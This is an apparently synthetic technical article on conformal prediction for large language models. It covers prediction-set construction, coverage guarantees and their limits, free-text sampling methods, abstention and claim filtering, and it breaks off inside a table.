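# Conformal prediction for language models and the relation between accuracy and certainty

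## What does a conformal prediction set guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of candidate answers. The user picks an error rate in advance, say 10%, and the method builds the sets so that they contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. It works with any predictive model, accurate or not, and assumes very little about the data. The sets differ in size from case to case, and a large set suggests that many answers remained plausible given the model's output.

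Researchers use the average size of a large language model's prediction sets over many questions as a measure of its uncertainty. (Large language models are the systems behind chatbots.) Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* and reported that more accurate models may be less certain than less accurate ones. How much we can trust that finding depends first on what a prediction set guarantees.

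Conformal prediction goes back to *Learning by Transduction* (1998), in which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik modified the support-vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to give a measure of confidence with each prediction. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, now the usual one, in 2002 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

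### Why the top probability is not enough

A model answering a multiple-choice question with four options might assign probabilities of 0.70 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.07 to C and 0.03 to D. The softmax function produces these numbers by taking the exponential of each of the model's raw scores and dividing it by the sum of all four exponentials, so they are positive and add up to 1. But softmax does not ensure that the probabilities match the model's accuracy. Answers given a probability of 0.70 might be right 70% of the time, or only half the time.

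A model's confidence can differ greatly from its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old 5-layer image network with a 110-layer one on the same photographs. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. In further tests, this gap grew as networks got deeper and wider.

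A second problem would remain even if the top probability were calibrated, because it doesn't show how the model distributes the rest. Two models can both give A 0.50, but one may give B 0.48, which narrows the question down to two options, while the other spreads the rest evenly over B, C and D.

Some vocabulary helps to keep these matters apart. *Accuracy* is the share of questions on which the top answer is right. *Calibrated confidence* means that stated probabilities match how often the answers are right: of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

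$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers at 0.6, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.075.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. The ability to tell them apart is called *discrimination*. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation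 gives 1.

The most common fix for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks. It divides all the model's raw scores by one number $T$, fitted on labelled data, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $T=2$, the four options above go from 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 to about 0.49, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.10. The order of the options stays the same, as Dabah and Tirer point out in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), so accuracy does not change.

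Conformal prediction leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, even if they are badly wrong, and uses labelled questions to determine how far down the list of candidates the set must extend to include the right answer often enough.

### From calibration data to a set

Split conformal prediction requires a trained model and *calibration data*, which are $n$ questions with known answers that the model did not train on. Despite their name, these data set a threshold and do not give the model calibrated confidence. The procedure has four steps.

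1. Choose a *nonconformity score* $s(x,y)$, a number that says how badly the candidate answer $y$ fits the model's output on question $x$. Higher is worse.
2. For each calibration question, compute the score of its *right* answer. This gives $n$ numbers, $s_1,\dots,s_n$.
3. Sort them and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate the user allows, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
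4. For a new question, put into the prediction set every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold: $C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is set to infinity and the set contains every candidate. With $\alpha=0.1$, this happens whenever there are fewer than nine calibration questions.

The simplest score for classification is one minus the probability the model gives the candidate:

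$$s_{\mathrm{LAC}}(x,y)=1-\hat p(y\mid x)$$

LAC stands for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier". Suppose the right answers to 19 calibration questions have these LAC scores, sorted from lowest to highest: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.83, 0.94. The last score means that the model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.06. With $\alpha=0.1$, $k=\lceil 20\times 0.9\rceil=18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.83. A candidate answer therefore enters the set if its probability is at least 0.17.

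On the question from the beginning, A (0.70) and B (0.20) pass, while C and D fail, so the prediction set is {A, B}. On an easier question, with probabilities 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the set has one member. If the model spreads its probability as 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.18, all four options get in. The error rate matters as much as the model does:

| Error rate $\alpha$ | $k$ | Threshold | Lowest probability admitted | Set for the first question |
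|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.61 | 0.39 | {A} |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.83 | 0.17 | {A, B} |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.94 | 0.06 | {A, B, C} |

### Why the coverage holds

*Coverage* is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer. The proof that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ is short and makes no assumptions about the quality of the model.

Call the score of the right answer to the new question $s_{n+1}$. Nobody knows this number yet, but it exists, and the set contains the right answer exactly when $s_{n+1}\le\hat q$. Now line up all $n+1$ scores, the $n$ from the calibration data and the new one, from smallest to largest, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score has no reason to land at one place in the line rather than another. Each of the $n+1$ ranks has probability $1/(n+1)$. And the new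 score is at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score exactly when its own rank in the full line is $k$ or lower. So

$$P(\text{right answer in the set})=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

Coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, because rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator. In the example with 19 calibration questions, coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. With 1,000 questions, it can exceed the target by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

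The argument also explains the "+1" in the formula. With ten calibration questions and $\alpha=0.1$, the formula gives the tenth smallest score, whose coverage on a new question is 10/11, or about 91%. Without the "+1", it would give the ninth smallest score, which covers 90% of the calibration questions but has a coverage of only 9/11, or about 82%, on a new question.

Ties between scores can only increase coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the lower bound of $1-\alpha$ still holds with ties, while the upper bound rises by the probability that the new score equals one of the old ones. Adding a tiny random number to each score removes ties, though practitioners usually do not do this.

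Because coverage also has a ceiling, two models that go through this procedure with the same error rate and enough calibration data end up with almost the same coverage, whatever their accuracy. The less accurate model's sets normally have to be larger to reach that coverage, which is the reasoning behind using set size as a measure of uncertainty.

The guarantee depends on each rank being equally likely, which in turn assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case among themselves would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Randomly dividing one benchmark into a calibration half and a test half therefore satisfies the assumption. It would not hold if the threshold were calibrated on school exam questions and then used on hospital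 notes.

The model's training can also break the assumption, in a way that is harder to notice. A model tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, so scores on the training examples are too low, and so is a threshold calculated from them. If a language model was trained on the calibration questions but not on the new questions, the two sets of scores are not interchangeable, even if the same examiners wrote every question.

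### Two scores with different aims

Any score gives valid coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using conformal prediction, because it determines which prediction sets the method produces.

LAC is designed to keep prediction sets small. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that if the model's probabilities are the true ones, a single probability cut-off applied to all cases gives the smallest average set size for a given coverage. Each candidate adds one to the size of its set and adds its own probability to the chance that the set contains the right answer. Reaching 90% coverage therefore takes the fewest candidates when the most probable ones are added first, across all questions at once.

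LAC can keep its average set small by covering hard questions less often than easy ones. In a made-up example, half the questions are easy, with true probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for the four answers, and half are hard, with 0.45, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.05. LAC includes only the most likely answer on easy questions and the top two on hard ones. Coverage is 97% on the easy half and 83% on the hard half, which averages to exactly 90%, and the average set size is 1.5. Reaching at least 90% on the hard half would require adding a third answer to those sets, which would raise the average size to 2.

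Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, objected to precisely this use of one cut-off for easy and hard cases alike. They started from an imaginary oracle that knows the true probabilities and, for each case separately, takes answers from the most likely downwards until their total reaches $1-\alpha$. With probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the oracle's 90% set has two members and its 50% set has one. Real models are not oracles, so Romano and colleagues turned the running total into a nonconformity score and let the calibration data decide where to stop. Their method goes by the name *adaptive prediction sets*, or APS. In its plain form the score adds up all probabilities at least as large as the candidate's own:

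$$s_{\mathrm{APS}}(x,y)=\sum_{y':\ \hat p(y'\mid x)\,\ge\,\hat p(y\mid x)}\hat p(y'\mid x)$$

For the question at the beginning, the APS scores of A, B, C and D are 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00. When a model is very confident, the scores are all close to 1, so tiny differences between them determine the size of a set.

APS has several versions. Romano and colleagues sometimes drop the last answer at random, which keeps coverage from overshooting the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) keeps the answer whose probability brings the total above the threshold, so that no set is empty. Ye and colleagues use the plain sum of probabilities as the score. These choices change set sizes, so two studies that both report APS results may not be measuring quite the same thing.

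LAC and APS can produce sets of very different sizes. Dabah and Tirer applied both to one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a 90% coverage target. The classifier's accuracy was 78.3%. Its sets held 1.95 labels on average under LAC and 6.34 under APS, and coverage was within a tenth of a point of the target under both. APS did better in the 5% of classes where coverage was furthest from 90%, with an average deviation of 16.0 points against 23.1 for LAC. Judged by average set size, the same model looks more than three times as uncertain under APS as under LAC, so comparing models by set size makes sense only when the score is held fixed.

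### What the 90% leaves open

A conformal prediction set guarantees *marginal coverage*, which is coverage averaged over all cases. Coverage can therefore be much lower for some groups than for others. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B still satisfy a 90% coverage guarantee.

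What one would like instead is *conditional coverage*: 90% within each subgroup, or, in its strictest form, 90% for every possible input $x$,

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Without assumptions about the distribution of the data, no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage, meaning coverage at each exact input. When inputs vary continuously, a classifier with that guarantee for every distribution would have to return every label each time, because no exact input comes up twice and the calibration data therefore hold no direct evidence about coverage at any one of them. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues start from this limit and look for weaker guarantees that are still achievable. APS is designed to approximate conditional coverage in practice, but its formal guarantee is the same marginal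 one that LAC has.

A more modest goal, coverage within each of a few groups named in advance, is achievable. If the procedure is run separately on each group, with its own threshold, the rank argument applies within that group. Each group then needs enough calibration data of its own. The same method works for classes of answer, where it can be badly needed. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of cases. A rule that controls only total coverage covers nearly every member of the common class but can miss much of the rare one.

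Marginal coverage is also averaged over the calibration data, so the 90% is an average over many repetitions with fresh calibration questions each time. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues show that actual coverage can be well below 90% with a single small calibration sample.

The guarantee also does not limit the size of the sets. If the scores were random noise, the procedure would return random sets of answers, just large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. Even without a model, returning all four options on nine questions out of ten and nothing on the tenth would meet the target, with an average set size of 3.6. How well a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones therefore has to be judged by how small the sets can be while coverage holds, not by coverage alone.

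Finally, the top answer may be wrong. A model that is right on half its questions can reach 90% coverage if its sets are big enough. An answer's presence in a set does not guarantee that it is correct, even if it is the only answer there. The 90% is the coverage across all sets, and single-answer sets may contain the correct answer more or less often than that, so {A} does not mean "A, with 90% certainty". Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend checking coverage separately for each set size.

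Very accurate models can also produce empty prediction sets. In Dabah and Tirer's tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, one network had an accuracy of 94.6%, above the 90% target. Its LAC sets averaged 0.91 labels, so some of them must have been empty. A set is empty when even the highest probability is below the cut-off, which means the model was comparatively unsure about that case. But an empty set counts as zero in the average, which makes the model look more certain.

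## How are prediction sets built for question answering?

Building a prediction set with conformal prediction requires a list of candidate answers and a nonconformity score for each one. Multiple-choice questions come with such a list, but for free-text questions researchers have had to find substitutes.

### Multiple choice

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt gives a question with options A to D and ends just before the answer letter, the raw scores of the four letters show how strongly the model favours each option. Softmax turns these four scores into probabilities. For example, raw scores of 13.15, 11.90, 10.85 and 10.00 give the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 from the earlier example. The remaining conformal steps are the same as for any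 other classifier.

Taking the softmax over the four answer letters discards the probability that the model gave to all other tokens. Two models can therefore end up with identical prediction sets even if one put 98% of its probability on the letters and the other put 2% on them because it was about to write a full sentence.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) published an early study of this kind, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They used LLaMA-13B, an openly available model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with four options. Because a model's answers depend on the wording of the prompt, they asked each question with ten prompts, each containing a different solved example, and averaged the probabilities. They used the LAC score, calibrated on half of each subject's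 questions, tested on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

Average coverage reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects. The set sizes varied a good deal, as this selection shows:

| Subject | Average set size, target 90% | Average set size, target 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Business ethics | 3.4 | 2.8 |
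| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

For comparison, returning all four options on a random 90% of questions, without any model, gives an average set size of 3.6, and on 80% of questions it gives 3.2. In college chemistry and formal logic, then, the model's probabilities were hardly any help in narrowing down the options. (Coverage overshot the target by a few points in some subjects, which makes the sets a little larger than necessary.)

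Sets were generally larger in subjects where the model was less accurate. Within subjects, the model's top answer was right less often when the set was larger. This is the study's main evidence for treating set size as a measure of uncertainty. In most subjects, sets with a single answer contained the right answer close to 90% of the time, although marginal coverage does not guarantee this.

However, better-calibrated confidence did not correspond to smaller prediction sets. Marketing had the smallest sets but also the highest expected calibration error, at 7%. High school biology had the lowest error, at 1%.

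Kumar and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. When they calibrated on high school computer science, coverage on business ethics fell to about 83%, probably because the computer science questions were easier for the model. Right answers in an easy subject have low nonconformity scores, so the threshold is low and excludes too many right answers in a harder subject. Coverage deviated less from the target between related subjects on which the model was about equally accurate, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

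### Free text: sampling until the set is good enough

A model asked to name the author of a novel can answer with any string of words. Computing a nonconformity score for one string is easy enough, but the last step of conformal prediction requires a score for every candidate, and every possible text is a candidate. The right answer may also have many acceptable wordings.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, replaced the list with sampling. Sampling an answer means letting the model write one while picking each token at random according to its probabilities, so that a second attempt can turn out differently. Their method grows a prediction set from such samples:

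1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality is too low. Quality here is the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. The measure of similarity is ROUGE-L, which compares texts by the words they share in the same order.
4. If it survives, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the set as a whole. Stop if this score is high enough, and otherwise go back to step 1, up to a maximum number of samples.

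The method has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping. Quach and colleagues tried measuring the confidence of the whole set by the quality of its best answer and, separately, by the sum of the qualities of all its answers.

Drawing a fixed number of samples gives too many on easy questions and too few on hard ones. If each sample had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, five samples would be enough for 90% coverage, because all five would miss only about 8% of the time. If the chance were 5%, it would take 45 samples. Nobody knows this chance for a new question, but a stopping rule that depends on the sampled answers can adapt the number of samples to the question.

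The ordinary conformal recipe sets one threshold by sorting scores, which does not work for three thresholds at once. Quach and colleagues used a procedure called Learn Then Test instead. It starts from a finite list of threshold combinations and treats each one as suspect: the hypothesis to refute is that this combination misses more often than the allowed error rate $\alpha$. A miss is a question whose set contains no acceptable answer. On $n$ calibration questions, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly $\alpha$:

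$$p=P\bigl(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le \text{number of misses}\bigr)$$

With 100 calibration questions and $\alpha=0.3$, a combination with 20 misses has a p-value of about 0.016 and passes a test at the 5% level. A combination with 25 misses has a p-value of about 0.16 and fails, even though 25% is below 30%, because a combination with a true miss rate of 30% could easily do that well by chance. Testing many combinations makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the procedure also needs a correction for multiple tests. Quach and colleagues used one part of the calibration data to rank the promising combinations, then tested them in that order on another part and stopped at the first failure. Among the combinations that passed, they chose the one with the best balance of small sets and few wasted samples.

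The resulting guarantee has two levels:

$$P\Bigl(P\bigl(C(X)\text{ contains an acceptable answer}\mid\text{calibration data}\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha\Bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is the coverage on new questions with the thresholds in use. The outer probability is the chance that the calibration data produce thresholds that reach the target coverage. With $\delta=0.05$, at most one calibration sample in twenty leads to coverage below the target. This guarantee is stronger than the ordinary one, under which coverage reaches the target only on average over many calibration samples. However, it is still marginal, meaning that coverage is averaged over questions. It also requires independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't apply to successive turns of a conversation.

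Quach and colleagues tested their method on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, as well as on news summaries and radiology reports. For TriviaQA, they prompted LLaMA-13B with 32 solved examples and no reference text, and drew at most 20 samples per question. An answer was acceptable only if it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitalization and punctuation. The miss rate, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the allowed rate.

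The simplest alternative keeps the first $k$ samples. Averaged over the achievable error rates, both ways of scoring the set also produced sets less than half as large as this alternative's. Much of this gain seems to come from removing duplicates. When Quach and colleagues added only the duplicate check to the simple alternative, its sets were about as small as the full method's, though it still drew more samples than necessary.

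The value of the guarantee depends on the check for acceptable answers. Exact matching counts a right answer as wrong if its wording isn't listed. Quach and colleagues prove that if the sets reach the target under an overly strict check like this one, they also reach it under the true standard, though the strict check makes the sets larger. The same doesn't hold for a check that is too lenient.

### When the model returns only text

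Some commercial services return a model's text without its token probabilities, which Quach and colleagues need for their quality score. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) developed a method that needs only the text. They ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

Estimating the model's probabilities from these counts to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, may take 9,604 samples per question. But conformal prediction depends only on the order of the scores, and a rough order takes far fewer samples. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, Su and colleagues found that answers that appeared more often in 20 samples also had a higher average probability under the model. They used 20 or 30 samples in most of their tests.

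Small numbers of samples lead to tied scores. With ten samples, an answer's frequency can only be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so many answers across the calibration data share a score. A threshold includes either all answers with the same score or none of them, which makes the sets too large and pushes coverage above the target.

The ties occur in two places. Answers to different questions can have the same frequency, and so can two answers to one question. Su and colleagues add a term for each case:

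$$s(x,y)=-F(y)+\lambda_1 H(x)-\lambda_2 S(y)$$

$F(y)$ is the frequency of answer $y$ among the $m$ samples. $H(x)$ is the normalised entropy of the question, a measure of how widely the samples are spread:

$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{y}F(y)\log F(y)$$

$H$ is 0 if all samples agree and 1 if all differ. Suppose the most common answer to each of two questions appears in six of ten samples. On the first question, the other four samples are split three to one between two answers, and $H$ is 0.39. On the second, the other four all differ, and $H$ is 0.53. With $\lambda_1=1$, the two leading answers are no longer tied. They score −0.21 and −0.07, and the first counts as the better fit because the other samples for its question are less scattered.

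$S(y)$ breaks ties between answers to the same question by measuring how similar each answer is to the most frequent one, using numerical representations of the words. In an example from Su and colleagues, the most common answer to a question about a musician was "Big Bill Broonzy". Two less common answers, "Bill Boonzy" and "Sir William Rockington", tied with each other, and the similarity term ranks the misspelling higher. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ come from a separate validation set.

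On TriviaQA with 20 samples and an error rate of 0.2, frequency alone produced sets of nearly 6.5 answers on average. The full score brought this down to 4.27. In their main tests, Su and colleagues compared their method with Conformal Language Modeling and with standard split conformal prediction, both of which used the probabilities of the model, Llama-2-13B. Average set sizes were as follows:

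| Data | Error rate $\alpha$ | Su and colleagues (text only) | Quach and colleagues | Standard split conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.20 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.25 | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| WebQuestions | 0.35 | 5.33 | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 2.68 | 2.86 | 3.01 |
| WebQuestions | 0.45 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.02 |
| WebQuestions | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.39 |

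WebQuestions consists of questions that people typed into a search engine. The text-only method had the smallest sets in every row except the strictest error rate on WebQuestions, where both other methods had clearly smaller sets. The differences are modest, and on TriviaQA at 0.20 they are tiny. Still, even without access to the probabilities, the text-only method did not do worse overall.

The approach also works for multiple choice, where the sampled answers are letters. On the 16 MMLU subjects that Kumar and colleagues used, with an error rate of 0.2, the text-only method had the smallest sets in nine subjects and tied for the smallest in three. It did slightly worse than the probability-based methods in business subjects such as marketing.

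Set size is less stable for free-text answers than for multiple choice, where it can't exceed the number of options, because it depends on how the answers are sampled. When Su and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of Llama-2-13B from 0.5 to 1.5, the average set was smallest at 0.75 and tended to grow above that, as the answers became more varied. Comparing two models by set size is therefore fair only if both use the same number of samples, the same temperature and the same check for acceptable answers.

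### When none of the samples is right

A prediction set made of sampled answers can't contain an answer that the model never produced. If each of 20 independent samples has a 5% chance of being right, all of them are wrong about 36% of the time, and changing the score or threshold can't fix that.

The error rates above show this effect. The table does not include 90 percent coverage, the usual target in multiple choice. Su and colleagues chose the error rates based on what each model could achieve on each dataset. For Vicuna-7B, a smaller model, the strictest error rate they reported on WebQuestions was 0.575, so even its largest sets lacked a correct answer for more than half of the questions.

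In their method, a calibration question gets an infinite nonconformity score if the right answer is not among the samples. When there are too many such questions for the chosen error rate, the threshold is also infinite. The prediction set then includes every sampled answer, but it may still not contain the right one. Quach and colleagues handle this problem by returning no thresholds for the task if no combination passes the test. The user then has to allow more errors or more samples.

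*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps questions that have no correct sampled answer in the calibration data, because removing them would change the distribution that the data are supposed to represent. Suppose 15% of questions have no correct sample. If one calibrates for 90% coverage on the remaining 85%, the sets cover 90% of those questions and none of the others, so actual coverage on new questions would be 76.5%.

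Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, turn the limit into a number to report before promising any coverage. Their *minimum risk level* is the lowest error rate that a given model can support with a given number of samples. They estimate it from $n$ calibration questions:

$$\alpha_{\min}=\frac{\text{number of calibration questions with no acceptable sample}}{n+1}$$

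With 1,000 calibration questions, 150 of them hopeless, the minimum is about 0.15. For any target above it, they look for the smallest sets that satisfy

$$\frac{\text{number of misses}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The added 1 counts the new question as a miss, as a precaution. With $\alpha=0.2$, this permits 199 misses. The hopeless questions account for 150 of them, so the method can allow 49 more to make the sets smaller. Because of the added 1, the target has to be slightly above the minimum, at 151/1,001 in this example rather than 150/1,001. With so many calibration questions, the difference hardly matters.

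Li and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including TriviaQA and sets of medical and financial questions, with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 4,000 questions per dataset and 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short of the target below the minimum and was close to the target or higher above it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but each further sample lowered it by less than the one before.

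In their experiments, changing the components of the nonconformity score left coverage broadly the same but noticeably changed set sizes, as the theory predicts. Merging answers that were nearly identical in meaning also made the sets smaller.

The minimum risk level depends on both the model and the criterion for an acceptable answer. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if a separate model scored its similarity to the reference answer above a threshold, 0.7 by default. A stricter threshold generally raised the minimum. A lenient threshold makes the model look more capable but the guarantee less useful, because an answer can be very similar to the reference and still get the key fact wrong.

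The minimum achievable error rate also matters when set size is used to measure uncertainty. If one model can reach an error rate of 0.1 and another only 0.3, their set sizes can't be validly compared at 0.1. The weaker model's set stops growing when the samples run out, so it may be small even when none of the samples is correct. Multiple choice with letter probabilities avoids this problem because every option is always available. Ye and colleagues used this format for their 2024 benchmark.

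### Refusing to answer

When a model can't answer a question, "I don't know" may serve the user better than a set of wrong answers. Two methods from 2026 include this option. Both return at most one answer, so they control how often that answer is wrong, and set size can't be used as a measure of uncertainty.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, change the distribution that responses are sampled from. A second language model rates each claim in a response between 0 and 1, and the product of these ratings is the response's score. The method discards all responses that score below a calibrated threshold and picks one of the rest at random. In statistics, a posterior is a distribution updated on a condition, which here is that the response's score meets the threshold.

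If no response passes the threshold, the method has nothing to pick from. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add to the pool a refusal that always passes. In their experiments it has a fixed weight of 0.1, so with 20 samples each response starts with a weight of 0.9/20, or 0.045. The chance of a refusal is then 10% if all 20 responses pass, about 31% if five pass (0.1 out of a total of 0.1 + 0.225), and 100% if none pass.

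To set the threshold, the method computes the expected loss on the calibration prompts at each possible value. A response with a false claim counts as an error, but a refusal never does. The method then takes the lowest threshold at which the average loss, with a small correction for the new prompt, stays within the allowed error rate. Raising the threshold can temporarily increase the loss, because it can remove a correct response while wrong ones remain. For each threshold, the method therefore uses the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one.

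Because refusals count as correct, even a weak model can achieve a low error rate by refusing more often, provided there are enough calibration prompts. The formal guarantee applies to picking from a finite pool of samples and extends to the model's full distribution only as the pool grows.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested posterior sampling with Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, but not on short-answer questions. It met its targets at every level they tried. In mathematics it compared well with deleting doubtful claims from a finished response. At high targets, deletion often left solutions incomplete, while posterior sampling more often returned a complete solution or none. On biographies, the responses it gave were better at strict targets, but when the average included refusals, the trimmed texts scored higher with the language model used as judge.

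*Conformal abstention* is an even simpler way to decide when to refuse. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes one answer, and the method computes an uncertainty score for it. A basic choice of score is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it wrote. The user decides what share of questions the model should answer, say 60%. The method then sets the threshold so that about 60% of the calibration answers score below it, with the usual conformal correction. Answers that score at or below the threshold go to the user, and the rest are replaced with "I don't know".

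The rank argument behind coverage applies directly here, and it guarantees that the model answers at least 60% of new questions. This step doesn't even need the right answers to the calibration questions. They matter for a second guarantee, about how often the given answers are correct, which rests on Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{answered})=\frac{P(\text{answered}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{answered})}$$

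Suppose the model would be right on 50% of questions if it answered them all, but it answers only the 60% that pass the threshold. If 80% of its right answers pass, then 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6, or about 67%, of the answers it gives are right. If the uncertainty score couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, only 60% of the right answers would pass and accuracy would stay at 50%, so the gain depends entirely on how well the score separates them.

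Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound from this formula by substituting conformal bounds for the two probabilities of answering. For $P(\text{right})$, they use the model's accuracy on the calibration data. This is an estimate, not a bound, so the second guarantee seems less firm than the first when there are few calibration questions. The user sets how often the model answers but can't directly set how often those answers are correct, say to 95%, because that depends on the model's accuracy and the quality of the score.

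An earlier version of conformal abstention, by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024), instead bounds the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly, according to Xu and colleagues. This share can be much lower than the error rate among answered questions. If a model answers only 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong, its errors make up 5% of all questions, but a user who receives an answer has a 50% chance of getting a wrong one.

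To better separate right answers from wrong ones, Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on signals from inside the language model, such as how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge change its internal representation as it writes. With Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, the AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.68 with plain perplexity to 0.83. It rose from 0.60 to 0.86 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 on CommonsenseQA. Averaged across six datasets, 75.0% of the answers given under conformal abstention were right, the highest figure among the methods compared. The advantage shrinks as the model answers more of the questions, because every method then approaches the model's plain accuracy.

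## How can false claims be removed from a long answer?

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, and a language model can get some of them wrong. A prediction set of ten biographies would be of little use, because each one might contain a different mistake. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed returning a single answer with the doubtful claims removed. Their method, *conformal factuality*, sets a cut-off for removing claims so that all the remaining ones are true with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

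### Finding the cut-off

A language model first splits the answer into short claims that people can check separately. Each claim gets a confidence score, where higher is better (the reverse of a nonconformity score). The method deletes every claim that scores at or below the cut-off, and a language model merges the rest back into prose. The most effective score in Mohri and Hashimoto's tests came from sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many supported the claim.

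We choose the cut-off using calibration answers whose claims are already labeled true or false. For each answer, we record the highest score among its false claims, or zero if it has none. A cut-off at or above that number would have removed every false claim from the answer. As before, we sort the $n$ numbers and use the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off, with $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.

Suppose nine calibration answers give 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. A model then writes an answer about Marie Curie with these five claims:

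| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
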